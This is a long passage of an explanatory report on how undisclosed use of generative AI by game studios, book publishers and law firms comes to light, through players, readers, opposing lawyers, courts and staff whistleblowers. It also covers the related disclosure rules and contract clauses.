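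The Steam page had its AI disclosure by 14 August. The next day Sacco posted that Karch had emailed her the previous night and "apologized unreservedly" for how he had spoken about her. Aftermath's *Saber Interactive's CEO Matt Karch Can Get In The Bin* (2026) reproduces her post and notes that she is a friend of several of the site's staff, though not of the article's writer or editor. She kept the email private, but by her account Karch also apologised for escalating the dispute and did not concede that ChatGPT had replaced her. The Polish journalist Petryszyn (2026), in *Saber ugina się po aferze z ChatGPT*, therefore overstates the apology by reporting that the firm had admitted what it did.

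Saber has not changed its position on the replacement. In WN Hub's *The chief creative officer at Saber Interactive has stated* (2026), published in September, Tim Willits calls Karch's remarks sarcasm and says Saber has never replaced anyone with AI.

Accounts differ on when Sacco left. 80 Level's *Saber Interactive CEO Responds To Claims Writer Was Replaced By AI* places her dismissal in 2025, but her LinkedIn profile lists her at Saber from July 2023 to July 2024. The profile fits the other evidence better. In December 2023 she posted about losing the project, and Karch said she was dismissed a few months after her removal from it. Another 80 Level article reports that he dated the removal to about three years before the dispute. She was probably removed from the project in late 2023 and dismissed in mid-2024.

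| What Sacco alleged | What Saber has said | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| AI produced all the passenger voices | AI tools generate voices | AI voices, but not that every voice is AI |
| Saber might not be disclosing AI on Steam | It always meant to, once the features were final | No label on 11 August and one by 14 August; no proof of intent to conceal |
| ChatGPT replaced her as writer | A more talented person replaced her | Only that she left the project while work on it continued |
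| ChatGPT was to write the remaining text | People wrote the campaign; AI generates missions in Free Ride mode | AI-generated missions in the side mode, but not how Saber produced the campaign text |

In the label, Saber also acknowledges AI use that Sacco had not mentioned in her first post, including some localisation and music on some of the game's radio stations. She may not have known about it, since she had left two years earlier. According to Petryszyn, Sacco could still access the development version on Steam until the dispute, but her remark that Saber might have "changed direction" suggests she had not used it to check.

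Players would probably have noticed some of this without Karch. An endless supply of passengers would lead players to wonder who wrote them, and Karch said that Saber was promoting the mode as a feature. Her post made the information public before release, when buyers could still use it. Players could not have discovered the alleged decision in 2023 to give a writer's work to a chatbot, and nobody has proved that part.

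### Activision and Warhorse

Staff at Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, supplied better evidence. In July 2024 WIRED reported, citing staff interviews and internal emails, that the company had approved image generators for concept art in 2023. It also reported that Activision had sold an AI-generated cosmetic item, a decoration players buy for their characters, in late 2023. An email from management is harder to dismiss than one former employee's memory, because the company cannot attribute it to a grudge.

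Then, in December 2024, players pointed to a picture in Call of Duty: Black Ops 6 as a sign of AI use, because it showed a zombie Santa Claus who appeared to have six fingers on one hand. Early in 2025, Activision acknowledged in a label on the game's Steam page that it had used generative AI tools to help develop some in-game assets, but it did not list them.

It has not been proved that Activision broke Steam's rule. The cosmetic item went on sale before Steam's form existed. The label came about two months after players saw the Santa picture, which would probably be a breach if AI made the picture. But Activision's general wording does not confirm that it did, and extra fingers are only a hint, since human artists make mistakes too. Staff had revealed that managers approved the tools and encouraged their use, which no picture could show. Most of what staff revealed concerned concept art,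 which Steam's form no longer covers unless it reaches players.

The claim against Warhorse Studios, which made the medieval role-playing game Kingdom Come: Deliverance 2, has less evidence behind it. Max Hejtmanek, a Czech-to-English translator, wrote on Reddit that Warhorse had told him on 27 March 2026 that his position was becoming "obsolete" because the studio was moving to AI translation. Moderators confirmed his identity through his LinkedIn profile, according to The Express Tribune's *Kingdom Come Deliverance 2 developer claims role replaced by AI* (2026), but this did not establish what the studio had told him. Warhorse at first declined to comment and later said that it did not see AI as a substitute for humans, as Carcasole reported.

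Hejtmanek described a plan for future work, so his post is not evidence that any game on sale contained undisclosed AI. If Warhorse does ship AI translations, Valve's wording would require a label because it explicitly covers localisation. Players might notice clumsy lines, but those are also common in human translations. An AI translation polished by an editor might look no different from Hejtmanek's own work, though the people who commissioned and edited the translation would know it was made with AI.

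### What players found, and what a supplier revealed

The Alters, a science-fiction survival game by the Polish company 11 bit studios, came out in June 2025 without an AI label. Players soon found a screen of background text that still included a chatbot's opening words, offering a revised version focused on scientific data. They also found a similar leftover in translated subtitles. Chatbot text like this is about as close to proof of AI use as a trace in a game can be, so players didn't need an insider to confirm it.

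The studio admitted both uses. It said that the background text was a placeholder left in by mistake, and that it had used AI to translate some videos added late in production, intending to replace the translations after release. By its count, these translations made up about 10,000 of the game's 3.4 million words across all languages, or 0.3%. Players could prove that the game contained AI text, but they could not check that figure. Only the studio's staff knew how much AI text there was in total and whether anyone had meant to replace it.

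Traces in the game and the studio's own statements revealed the AI use in Clair Obscur: Expedition 33. Soon after the game's release in April 2025, players noticed odd textures (the images that cover surfaces in a game) on some posters. Sandfall Interactive, the French studio that made the game, replaced them within days. The game's producer later told the Spanish newspaper El País that the studio had used a little AI. Sandfall said the textures were placeholders that its checks had missed.

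In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from Sandfall's game, including game of the year. The organisers did not allow generative AI, and said the studio had agreed when entering that it had used none. They said Sandfall then confirmed, on the day of the ceremony, that it had used AI art in production. The entry was wrong, but nobody has shown that the studio meant to deceive, and whoever filled it in may not have known about the posters. Sandfall's confirmation was stronger evidence than the players' discovery, since a human artist might have made an odd texture. The organisers had asked a direct question and could take back a prize, so they did not need a whistleblower.

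In both of these games, players recognised AI-generated placeholders that had been left in the released version. Most game workers accept temporary AI content, and in the GamesIndustry.biz survey, 82.9% accepted AI-generated placeholder audio that actors would later replace. A studio that forgets to remove a placeholder can commit a breach and leave the evidence in the game for players to find.

Information about Capcom, the Japanese publisher of Resident Evil and Monster Hunter, came from a supplier. In 2026 a Google Cloud executive named Capcom as a user of its AI. Suppliers name well-known customers to attract others, so this was hardly a leak by a whistleblower. The relationship was also already public, because early in 2025 a Capcom technical director had described in an interview with Google Cloud Japan how the company was testing AI to generate ideas for the huge number of objects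 in a game's world. Neither the executive's remark nor the interview shows that AI content reached players.

### Which uses only staff could reveal

How easily players can find AI use depends mostly on how much work people do on the output before release.

| Kind of AI use | What a player can tell | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited text | Sometimes certain, if a chatbot's reply is left in | The Alters |
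| Unretouched pictures | Grounds for suspicion that the studio may confirm | Clair Obscur, Call of Duty |
| Content generated during play | Often apparent from how the game works | Rideshare "Stimulator" |
| Voices | Sometimes audible, but less so as the technology improves | Rideshare "Stimulator" |
| Edited dialogue or translation | Little or nothing | Sacco's and Hejtmanek's claims |
| Concept art and brainstorming | Nothing, unless some of it ships | Activision, Capcom |
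| A decision to replace a worker with AI | Nothing | Sacco's and Hejtmanek's claims |

Uses in the last two rows mostly fall outside Steam's rule. Valve limited the form to content that players consume, which dropped many of the uses that only staff could have reported. A contract or award that covers all of production still depends on what staff know or on the studio's honesty.

Steam's rule depends most on insiders when people have edited AI content before it reaches players, as with a polished translation or a rewritten script. Such uses may be more common in games that sell. Among games with an AI label, fragwyz found that 18% of successful ones mentioned AI localisation, compared with 6% of flops, and 24% mentioned AI voices, compared with 8% of flops. The flops relied more on AI art, which players are better at spotting.

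These few cases cannot show how often each channel works, because a studio that edited its AI text well and kept its staff happy would not appear among them. No staff account proved a breach of Steam's rule without an admission from the studio. Players of The Alters found the best evidence of AI content in a finished game, while the best evidence of how a company had decided to use AI came from Activision's internal emails.

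## Publishing: AI use by authors and AI use by publishers

In book publishing, authors and publishers can hide AI use from each other. An author may submit a chatbot's prose as their own, and a publisher may use a chatbot to write marketing copy for the author's book. Readers and detection software have exposed several authors, but most of what the public knows about publishers' AI use comes from their staff.

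### Shy Girl

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel Shy Girl in February 2025, and it reached the top of Amazon's horror chart that spring. In May a reader on Reddit complained of odd formatting and wondered whether AI had written the entire book. Wildfire, an imprint of the publisher Hachette, nevertheless bought it directly from Ballard and released it in Britain in November. Orbit, another Hachette imprint, was preparing the American edition. Dorn (2026) writes in the New Statesman article *Publishers don’t know how to deal with AI* that it took another long Reddit post and a three-hour YouTube video to bring Ballard down. Hachette withdrew the book in March 2026.

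The evidence came from the novel's prose. Dorn notes that the word "sharp" appears more than 180 times, and readers had complained for months about nonsensical metaphors. FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*, a summary of reporting by the New York Times, adds that the founder of the detection company Pangram tested the novel and found that 78% of it appeared to be AI-generated. The newspaper also ran several detectors itself. A detector can be wrong about a passage, but chance errors are unlikely to explain flags across most of a novel.

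Ballard denied using AI to write the book and blamed an acquaintance who had edited it, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026). Nobody has publicly proved who put AI text into the novel. The acquaintance is the obvious witness if Ballard's account is right, but if it is wrong, she may be the only witness, because a novelist working alone has no staff. Relying on insiders assumes that someone inside the deployer knows about the AI use and could report it, and that person may not exist when the deployer is a single author. Hachette's editors were not much better placed than anyone else to know about the AI use, because they were reading the same text.

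### Thélyson Orélien's working files

Accusations against the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien also began online, but his publisher then examined more than the finished book. His novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die") won the Prix Fnac and was longlisted for the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize. Somers and Hershberger (2026), writing in the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch, trace the first accusations to an anonymous X account in September 2026. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Le roman phénomène de la rentrée littéraire* that the AI detector Pangram rated several passages "100% AI", but warned that such a tool cannot settle the matter. The Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its longlist.

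The anonymous accuser could in principle have been an insider. In early October, for *Qui se cache vraiment derrière l’affaire Thélyson Orélien ?*, Bloj (2026) interviewed a young researcher who had co-founded a collective called Balance ton Claude (roughly "Denounce your Claude"). If the collective ran the X account, the accusation probably came from outsiders.

Orélien tried to document how he had written the novel, and his Quebec publisher, Éditions du Boréal, said it had supported him in gathering proof. On 17 October, Glorieux (2026) reported in *Allégations d'IA* that Orélien had given up the attempt. Four days later, Boréal announced that new evidence indicated AI had been used in writing the novel, although he had repeatedly assured the firm that he had not used it. Boréal will not reprint the book or publish any more of his work, according to La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé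 l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026).

The new evidence came from early versions of the manuscript. Boréal says it gathered all the working versions and commissioned an outside analysis, which found traces of AI tags in the files' metadata (Nacer, 2026, *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*). The names of the analyst and of whoever handed over the files do not appear to be public. Boréal's editors would have had any drafts Orélien sent them, but earlier ones would probably have come from him or someone else with access to them. An employee may have helped, but Boréal credits the analysis with the discovery.

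The tags are better evidence than a detector's score, but Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, cautions that they do not show what the AI did. The tags could in principle come from a chatbot that drafted a chapter or from a tool that corrected the grammar. Orélien maintains that he wrote the book himself, according to RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026).

Boréal's search was in effect an audit of one author, and it produced evidence no reader could have obtained. This counts against the premise that audits cannot fill the gap, at least where a publisher can collect an author's drafts. But Boréal looked only after a public scandal gave it a reason to, and few publishers would pay to have every manuscript forensically examined.

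Other authors' AI use has also been discovered without insiders. Northeastern University reported that in May 2026 readers found that a chatbot had invented some of the citations and source material in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI. Smaller uses are harder to find. According to Somers and Hershberger, Philippe Jaenada, who won the 2026 Goncourt, has said that he used AI three times in his winning novel to "play with the reader", once for a single sentence. A detector could hardly have identified one sentence reliably, so in such cases the public depends on the author to disclose it.

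### What publishing staff told WIRED

Readers have much less evidence when the publisher is the one using AI. In October 2026 WIRED published an account based on interviews with more than two dozen publishing workers, who spoke anonymously to protect their jobs. The little-known news site Bot Mutiny summarises it in *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026). Workers said all three companies used AI without public disclosure or authors' consent. Staff used it to write back-cover copy, emails to literary agents, and publicity and marketing material, and to help design covers, often because executives wanted them to.

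One HarperCollins employee said that senior leaders bought licences for the chatbot Claude and soon realised they did not know what to use it for. The company then made dozens of staff serve as "AI Champions", who had to think of uses for the tools at monthly meetings. Someone who attended one of these meetings said that employees raised legal, ethical and environmental concerns, and that the person running it dismissed these as "the cost of doing business". HarperCollins did not respond to WIRED.

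Simon & Schuster staff recalled a workshop with OpenAI representatives where one recommended use of AI was writing emails to literary agents. They also said the company offered $10,000 in May 2024 for the best idea for using AI. Wibke Grutjen, a spokesperson for the publisher, told WIRED that staff had access to a limited number of AI tools but did not have to use them, and that the company prohibited any tool it had not approved. This reply confirms that the company provides AI tools, but not what staff use them for.

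Hachette gave a more specific reply, saying it supported AI for "operational purposes" that helped books reach more readers, but not for creative uses, which it said included communicating with authors and partners. But literary agents had begun to suspect that some editors at large publishers were writing rejection letters with AI, and employees at all three firms told WIRED they believed the agents were right. If a Hachette editor did this, it was either shadow AI or a sign that the company was not following its stated policy. An employee's belief that colleagues use AI is, however, weaker evidence than having seen them do it.

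Many of the workers' fears had little to do with disclosure. International Business Times UK lists copyright, surveillance and job losses among them. Employees at Simon & Schuster gathered signatures against software from Skan AI, which they feared would monitor them and then help to replace them. They understood that a trial was already under way. In a memo on 6 October, chief executive Greg Greeley acknowledged that the company had been exploring one of Skan's products but said it had not decided to use it. He wrote that he had not seen the material about it until staff raised their concerns the day before. The memo is the clearest admission that staff obtained from any of the three firms, but it concerns how the company might monitor its workers rather than anything it had failed to tell authors or readers.

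AI use in marketing is probably fairly common, given the number of sources and the similarities between their accounts. But the public cannot tell how many of the sources worked at each firm or how many saw a given use firsthand. Bot Mutiny's summary also does not identify any book whose cover or blurb (the promotional text on the back) came from AI.

### Other witnesses to publishers' AI use

In early 2026, Dorn asked more than 30 book editors how they were dealing with AI-generated submissions, and none would comment. One person eventually agreed to talk, but only if she was identified simply as a worker in corporate publishing. She said that operational staff were already using AI and seemed positive about it, and that there was talk of having it write blurbs. This fits what WIRED's sources described six months later. But because she did not name her employer, nobody can check her account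 against any firm's contracts or policies.

In April 2026, the novelist Mesha Maren made a more pointed accusation in *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI*, an essay for the newsletter zonamotel. The essay contrasted Hachette's treatment of Ballard with its contacts with Alighieria, a Spanish company whose software corrects grammar and style, checks facts and writes promotional text. Alighieria's co-founder acknowledged the talks but would not discuss their content. He later demanded a correction, saying that his company was not working with Hachette Livre, the French parent company, and had never had a commercial relationship with it. The essay had originally said the two were negotiating, and Maren changed this to "talked". An unnamed employee at Little, Brown, a Hachette imprint, told Maren that staff were "happy to learn about AI tools" for repetitive production work. Hachette did not respond.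 The essay is good evidence of Hachette's interest in AI editing but, despite its title, does not show that Hachette used Alighieria's software on a book.

Maren also quotes Gordon Wise, a literary agent who told the trade magazine The Bookseller that some editors were allegedly putting submitted manuscripts through ChatGPT for summaries and comparisons. His claim is hearsay, based on what he heard at the London Book Fair, where he was told the practice was widespread. If true, it would be a serious matter for authors. One of WIRED's sources said that several editors at HarperCollins had asked whether they could paste a whole manuscript into an outside AI tool, and that the company's lawyers had told them not to. If an editor did it anyway, that editor might be the only person who knew.

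Authors sometimes notice signs of AI use by their own publishers. One bestselling author told WIRED that marketing copy for their novel contained quotations that were not in the book, according to The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors*. The author said the publisher "gaslit" them when confronted. Chatbots often invent quotations, and a novelist is well placed to notice a line they never wrote. A careless employee can also misquote a book, so invented quotations don't prove AI use, but they give an author a reason to ask. If the quotations had been accurate, the author would have had no such clue, and only the publisher's staff would have known how the copy was written.

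Other employees told WIRED that Macmillan, another of the five largest US publishers, had encouraged them to use a chatbot called NOA for emails and market research. They said the company had since phased out NOA and was now trying to bring in Google's Gemini. A Macmillan spokesperson said its leadership had given no directives to use Gemini for any part of the publishing process, which leaves open whether staff used it without being told to.

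### What the contracts require

To show a breach, someone has to match a particular use of AI to a particular promise. The promises that publishers and authors make to each other are mostly in private contracts.

Penguin Random House requires authors to deliver "original" work, but it finds the word ambiguous enough that it has also trained editors to discuss limits on AI with authors individually, Publishers Weekly (2026) reports. An originality requirement most obviously forbids copying. A paragraph from a chatbot may copy nobody and still not be the author's own work, so a publisher that relied on this word alone could face a dispute. Orélien's repeated assurances to Boréal left less room for argument, because they were false if he used AI to write the novel, whatever "original" means. La Télé also reported that he had admitted to plagiarism while denying AI use. Any copied passages in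 the novel would breach an originality clause much more clearly than AI-generated ones.

It is harder to say which rule Ballard would have broken. Hachette has an extensive policy that bars authors from most uses of AI, according to Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026). But Foster writes in *Publishing's Thoughts on AI*, a personal newsletter, that none of the five largest publishers has a public, house-wide rule against authors using AI tools. Both could be right if Hachette's policy allows some uses or is not a public, house-wide rule. Ballard's contract does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether she had to disclose AI editing. Publishers themselves may not have settled on a standard. The publishing journalist Jane Friedman says in Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) that publishers and agents are struggling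 to decide how much AI assistance would cost them more money than the book could make. A book can fail that commercial test without any breach of contract.

Some contracts give publishers considerable freedom to use AI. Maren quotes a clause from recent contracts at Knopf, an imprint of Penguin Random House, in which the author agrees that the publisher may use the work with "Publisher-controlled AI-powered tools" in the normal course of its operations. The clause gives indexing, search terms and book club questions as examples, but is expressly not limited to them. An author who has signed it would struggle to object if Knopf's own software read the manuscript and drafted a blurb. "Publisher-controlled" probably does not cover an editor's private ChatGPT account, and whether AI line editing is part of "normal" operations is debatable. The quoted wording does not oblige Knopf to tell the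 author when it uses the tools.

Umair Kazi, policy director of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has criticised clauses that allow AI in a publisher's "regular practice" without defining the term, according to the website Ebooks Depository. The Guild wants publishers to get written consent for any editorial use of AI. The software vendor Writeo reports that the Guild's model contract would stop publishers from editing with AI or uploading manuscripts to platforms that train on them. Writeo also reports that Penguin Random House has added a requirement to get authors' consent before using AI for translations, audiobooks or cover art. If so, the same publishing group asks for consent when AI replaces a translator or illustrator but takes general permission in advance for routine office work.

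| Clause | Who has to comply | Does it require disclosure of AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| The work must be "original" (Penguin Random House) | Author | Not expressly |
| The publisher may use its own AI tools on the work (Knopf) | Nobody, since it is a permission | No, beyond the general notice in the contract |
| AI translations, audiobooks and covers need consent (Penguin Random House, according to Writeo) | Publisher | Yes, because the publisher has to ask |
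| The manuscript may not go into a chatbot (some literary agents) | Publisher | No, but any such use is a breach |

A consent clause in effect requires disclosure, because a publisher cannot ask for permission without revealing what it wants to do. The WIRED sources' claim about AI cover design could therefore matter more than their claims about blurbs. If a publisher had promised to ask an author before using AI on a cover and did not, that use would be undisclosed. But the consent clause that Writeo describes comes from Penguin Random House, which is not one of the three firms in WIRED's first account, and nobody has publicly linked a particular AI cover to a contract that required consent.

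Readers have even less to rely on. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in June 2025 more than 1,100 people signed a petition within a day in support of an open letter from authors. The letter asked publishers to promise never to release books "created by machines", not to replace staff with AI and to hire only human audiobook narrators. These requests were not binding. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not help readers much either, since the European Commission excludes novels and most advertising copy from the rule on AI-written text.

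Most of what publishing staff revealed was therefore AI use that publishers had kept secret, and none of it has so far led to a proven breach of contract. This is partly because the staff who know about the AI use have rarely read the author's contract. The author has read it, but can't tell from an anonymous interview that names no titles whether the publisher broke it. The author could check if a member of staff privately told them how AI was used on their book. Staff can also check for a breach when their own agreement requires notice of AI use, as the union contract at the news site Politico did.

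### The publishers' case for not giving notice

Publishers can reasonably argue that they don't need to announce routine marketing tools. Customers are paying for the novel, and the blurb on the back is usually unsigned, so few readers can have relied on a particular person having written it. Publishers do not normally announce that a freelancer wrote the copy or that a designer used image-editing software. If AI helps a small marketing team promote more books, authors benefit too. One of WIRED's sources described teams that had been cut to five or six people and were handling two or three times as many books.

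The general practice was not much of a secret either. Fortune (2024) had already presented generative AI marketing tools as a way for publishers such as Pan Macmillan and Hachette to find new readers for their older books. An author who signs a contract like Knopf's also has some notice that the publisher may use AI.

This argument is convincing for an accurate blurb or a list of search terms. It also explains why a publisher might object to AI in a manuscript while using it in marketing, since the publisher is paying for the author's prose. It is much weaker for a rejection letter sent under an editor's name, because the agent who receives the letter assumes that the editor read the book and formed an opinion, and may advise the author on revisions accordingly. Uploading a manuscript is a separate issue, because the author may have a legal interest in where the text goes.

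Authors also can't tell from a general permission whether or how AI was used on their own books. Emma Dries, an agent who used to work in editorial at HarperCollins and Penguin Random House, told WIRED that publishers need to be clear about "what is being used and when". A publisher could largely do this by giving each author a list of its approved tools and their uses, without labeling every blurb. Staff could also compare the list with what they see at work.

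## Law firms: opponents find invented cases, but not hidden billing

Litigation is the strongest counter-example to the argument that enforcement depends on insiders. A lawyer who suspects an opponent of using AI can look up every case the opponent cites, and a court may make the opponent pay for the time spent checking, whereas an author who suspects a publisher has little evidence to check. But courts mostly see the work a firm files with them, and rarely see its bills, chatbot prompts or promises to clients.

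### How outsiders catch invented cases

Lawyers in the United States support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions and where they were published. A chatbot drafting a brief may invent a decision or a quotation, an error commonly called a hallucination. An invented case is an unusually good trace of AI use because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether the case exists.

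Unchecked AI drafts often contain an invented case. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or paired a case name with another case's reference fell from about 25% in early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, but had risen to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If *h* is that share and errors are independent, a brief with *n* citations contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For a brief with 20 citations, that is 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate and 22% at the lowest rate. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both figures.

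Opposing lawyers have the databases to check citations, and their client gains if the other side's brief is discredited. Courts increasingly compensate them too. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes several US cases in which judges made lawyers pay their opponents for dealing with fake citations, including just over $8,000 in an Oregon case. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that caught them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who uncovered his AI use.

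Lawyers who miss an opponent's invented cases can lose out. In Noland v. Land of the Free (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 but awarded the opponents nothing, because they seemed to have noticed the fabrications only after the court did. Judges disagree about how much checking to expect. A Minnesota trial court expects lawyers to do a basic check of the other side's cases, according to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*. Utah's appeal court, however, has written that nobody can require lawyers to verify every citation. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope".

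Even with these incentives, opposing lawyers and judges sometimes miss invented cases. The ABA Journal describes a California dispute over shared custody of a dog, in which one lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer repeated them without noticing in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. The second lawyer's client then appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on fake cases. The appeal court agreed that the judge had been wrong, but held that the client had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

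Software could make such failures rarer. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the citation errors in a set of 1,300 legal excerpts. Judging by its overall score, roughly six in ten of its flags were wrong, but a lawyer can check a flagged citation far more easily than a teacher or publisher can check a flagged paragraph. Newer models probably do better.

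### What the Charlotin database can show

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-invented material. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Charlotin added an average of about five cases a day over that period.

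Most of the American cases involve people representing themselves, not law firms. Vaquill counted 885 entries for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. They include warnings as well as punishments, and only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction.

The database has no column for who spotted the error, so it cannot show how many discoveries came from opponents, judges or insiders. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked at 114 of the American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. The opposing lawyers, the court or both identified the errors in all of them, but she did not count how often each came first. An insider could have tipped off an opponent without the court learning of it. A sample of court decisions also leaves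 out any fake citation that a paralegal caught before filing.

Pfefferkorn found that half of the 129 firms and offices involved were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. A lawyer working alone may have no colleague who could report anything. Lawyers at large firms have colleagues, but those colleagues may not catch the errors either. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, admitted to a bankruptcy court that an emergency motion contained citation errors and that its lawyers had not followed its AI policies. Barago writes that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell's own review then found more in earlier filings.

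These cases are good evidence that outsiders can detect careless AI use, but most don't count as undisclosed deployments. The lawyers broke their duty to check what they filed, which applies whether or not they used AI. Some judges do require a declaration about AI, but Vaquill notes that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered and rejected such a rule for all its cases. If a lawyer checks every citation and then lies on a declaration, opponents have nothing to find.

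### Who knew inside three firms

In May 2025, the Utah Court of Appeals dealt with a petition in *Garner v. Kadince* that cited a case, *Royer v. Nelson*, which the opposing lawyers could find only in ChatGPT. An unlicensed law clerk had drafted the petition with the chatbot. The lawyer who signed it had not checked it, and a second lawyer named on it had not helped draft it. Both told the court that they had not known the clerk had used ChatGPT, and that their firm had never discussed AI. The clerk had not told anyone, according to Ars Technica's *Law clerk fired over ChatGPT use after firm’s filing used AI hallucinations*.

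The firm dismissed the clerk, according to The Guardian, which cited a local television station. The court ordered the signing lawyer to pay the opponents' fees for responding and to give $1,000 to a legal charity. It also ordered both lawyers to refund their client. It did not find that they had lied to the court, because that finding would have required that they acted knowingly or recklessly.

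The associate in the second case worked at Cozen O'Connor, a large firm that prohibited lawyers from using public AI tools to produce client work. In May 2025, weeks after he joined, the firm filed a brief in a Nevada court with citations that ChatGPT had invented. LawNext's *Nevada Judge Takes Creative and Unusual Approach to Combat AI-Generated Fictitious Citations* (2025) reports that the judge's investigation revealed several of them, but it is unclear whether the other side had alerted him first. The lead lawyer had signed the brief without knowing that ChatGPT had been used. According to Futurism, the firm said the associate had filed an early, uncorrected draft by accident.

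Cozen O'Connor confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *Cozen O’Connor Fires Associate Over AI-Generated Fake Case Cites* (2025) that it had fired the associate. It kept the lead lawyer. The judge ordered both lawyers off the case, fined each $2,500 and referred them to the state bar for discipline. He then suspended these penalties on condition that the lawyers tell the bar's leaders and their old law schools what they had done and offer to teach others about it.

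In Lacey v. State Farm, the law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented the same client in an insurance dispute. An Ellis George lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers put the research into a brief. Nobody at either firm seems to have checked it. In an order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), the special master, a retired judge appointed to handle part of the case, found that about 9 of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the authorities did not exist. He accepted sworn statements that the K&L Gates lawyers had not known AI was used and had not asked.

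The special master discovered the problem himself when he looked up decisions that had interested him. The opponents had little chance to find it first because both sides filed their briefs at the same time. When he asked about two citations, K&L Gates removed them and sent back the brief without mentioning AI. The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors. He struck out the briefs, denied the client the documents she had sought, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not penalize any individual lawyer.

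As far as the public record shows, only the person who used AI in each of these cases knew about it, so an insider could have reported it only by confessing. The Utah and Nevada cases involved shadow AI, and in Lacey a lawyer at one firm didn't tell another firm about the AI use. When one person drafts alone and colleagues trust the result, insiders lose their supposed advantage, which is that many people see how work gets done.

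Once a fake citation came to light, though, the courts could demand an explanation. In Lacey, the sworn statements and the AI-generated outline emerged only after an order from the special master. In a patent case against the retailer Overstock, a judge asked the plaintiff's lawyers which AI platform they had used and whether their client knew, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025). Lawyers have reason to answer candidly, because several courts have written that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

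Some lawyers have blamed subordinates for faulty filings. Vaquill cites a Colorado lawyer who knew about fake citations before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed a legal intern. An Arizona judge rejected lawyers' claim that a law clerk had filed the wrong version of a brief. Junior employees who know about AI use therefore have some reason to put a warning in writing, even if they never intend to report it outside the firm.

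### Hours, secrets and broken promises

A court that learns of a fake citation can question the lawyers about their AI use, but much legal work never reaches a court, and most bills go only to the client. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, set out how lawyers should charge for AI-assisted work in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form.

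Under the opinion that Thomson Reuters quotes, lawyers who charge by the hour "must bill for their actual time". LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI, ABA Says Lawyers Must Have* (2024) gives the ABA's example of a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool to draft a pleading. The lawyer can charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Lawyers also cannot normally charge a client for learning to use AI in general. The ABA considers that charging the same fixed fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster.

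Suppose a motion used to take an associate six hours at $500 an hour, and now takes 15 minutes of prompting and 75 minutes of review. The firm can charge $750 for those 90 minutes. If it still bills $3,000, the client overpays by $2,250, though the work may be good. An honest firm loses that revenue unless it finds other work for the associate, so hourly billing gives firms a motive to hide how much AI has helped. The dishonest firm's breach is claiming that a person worked for six hours. An accurate bill can sometimes leave out AI, since the ABA accepts that firms may not need to tell clients about it in some circumstances.

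Companies and insurers hire auditors to examine legal bills, bankruptcy courts review some lawyers' fees, and a party ordered to pay the other side's costs can challenge the hours. But an auditor without access to the firm's records can usually judge only whether the hours are reasonable for the task, and six hours looks reasonable for a motion that took six hours before AI. Such bills will look less reasonable as clients learn how quickly AI can draft. Until then, the people best placed to know whether a bill overstates the hours are those who did the work or edited the time entries.

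Lawyers must also keep clients' information confidential. The ABA says they need a client's informed consent before putting such information into an AI tool that may learn from it. SB 574, which the California Senate has passed, would prohibit entering confidential client information into AI tools, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. An associate who pastes a client's merger plans into a personal chatbot account may leave no sign of it in the memo the client receives.

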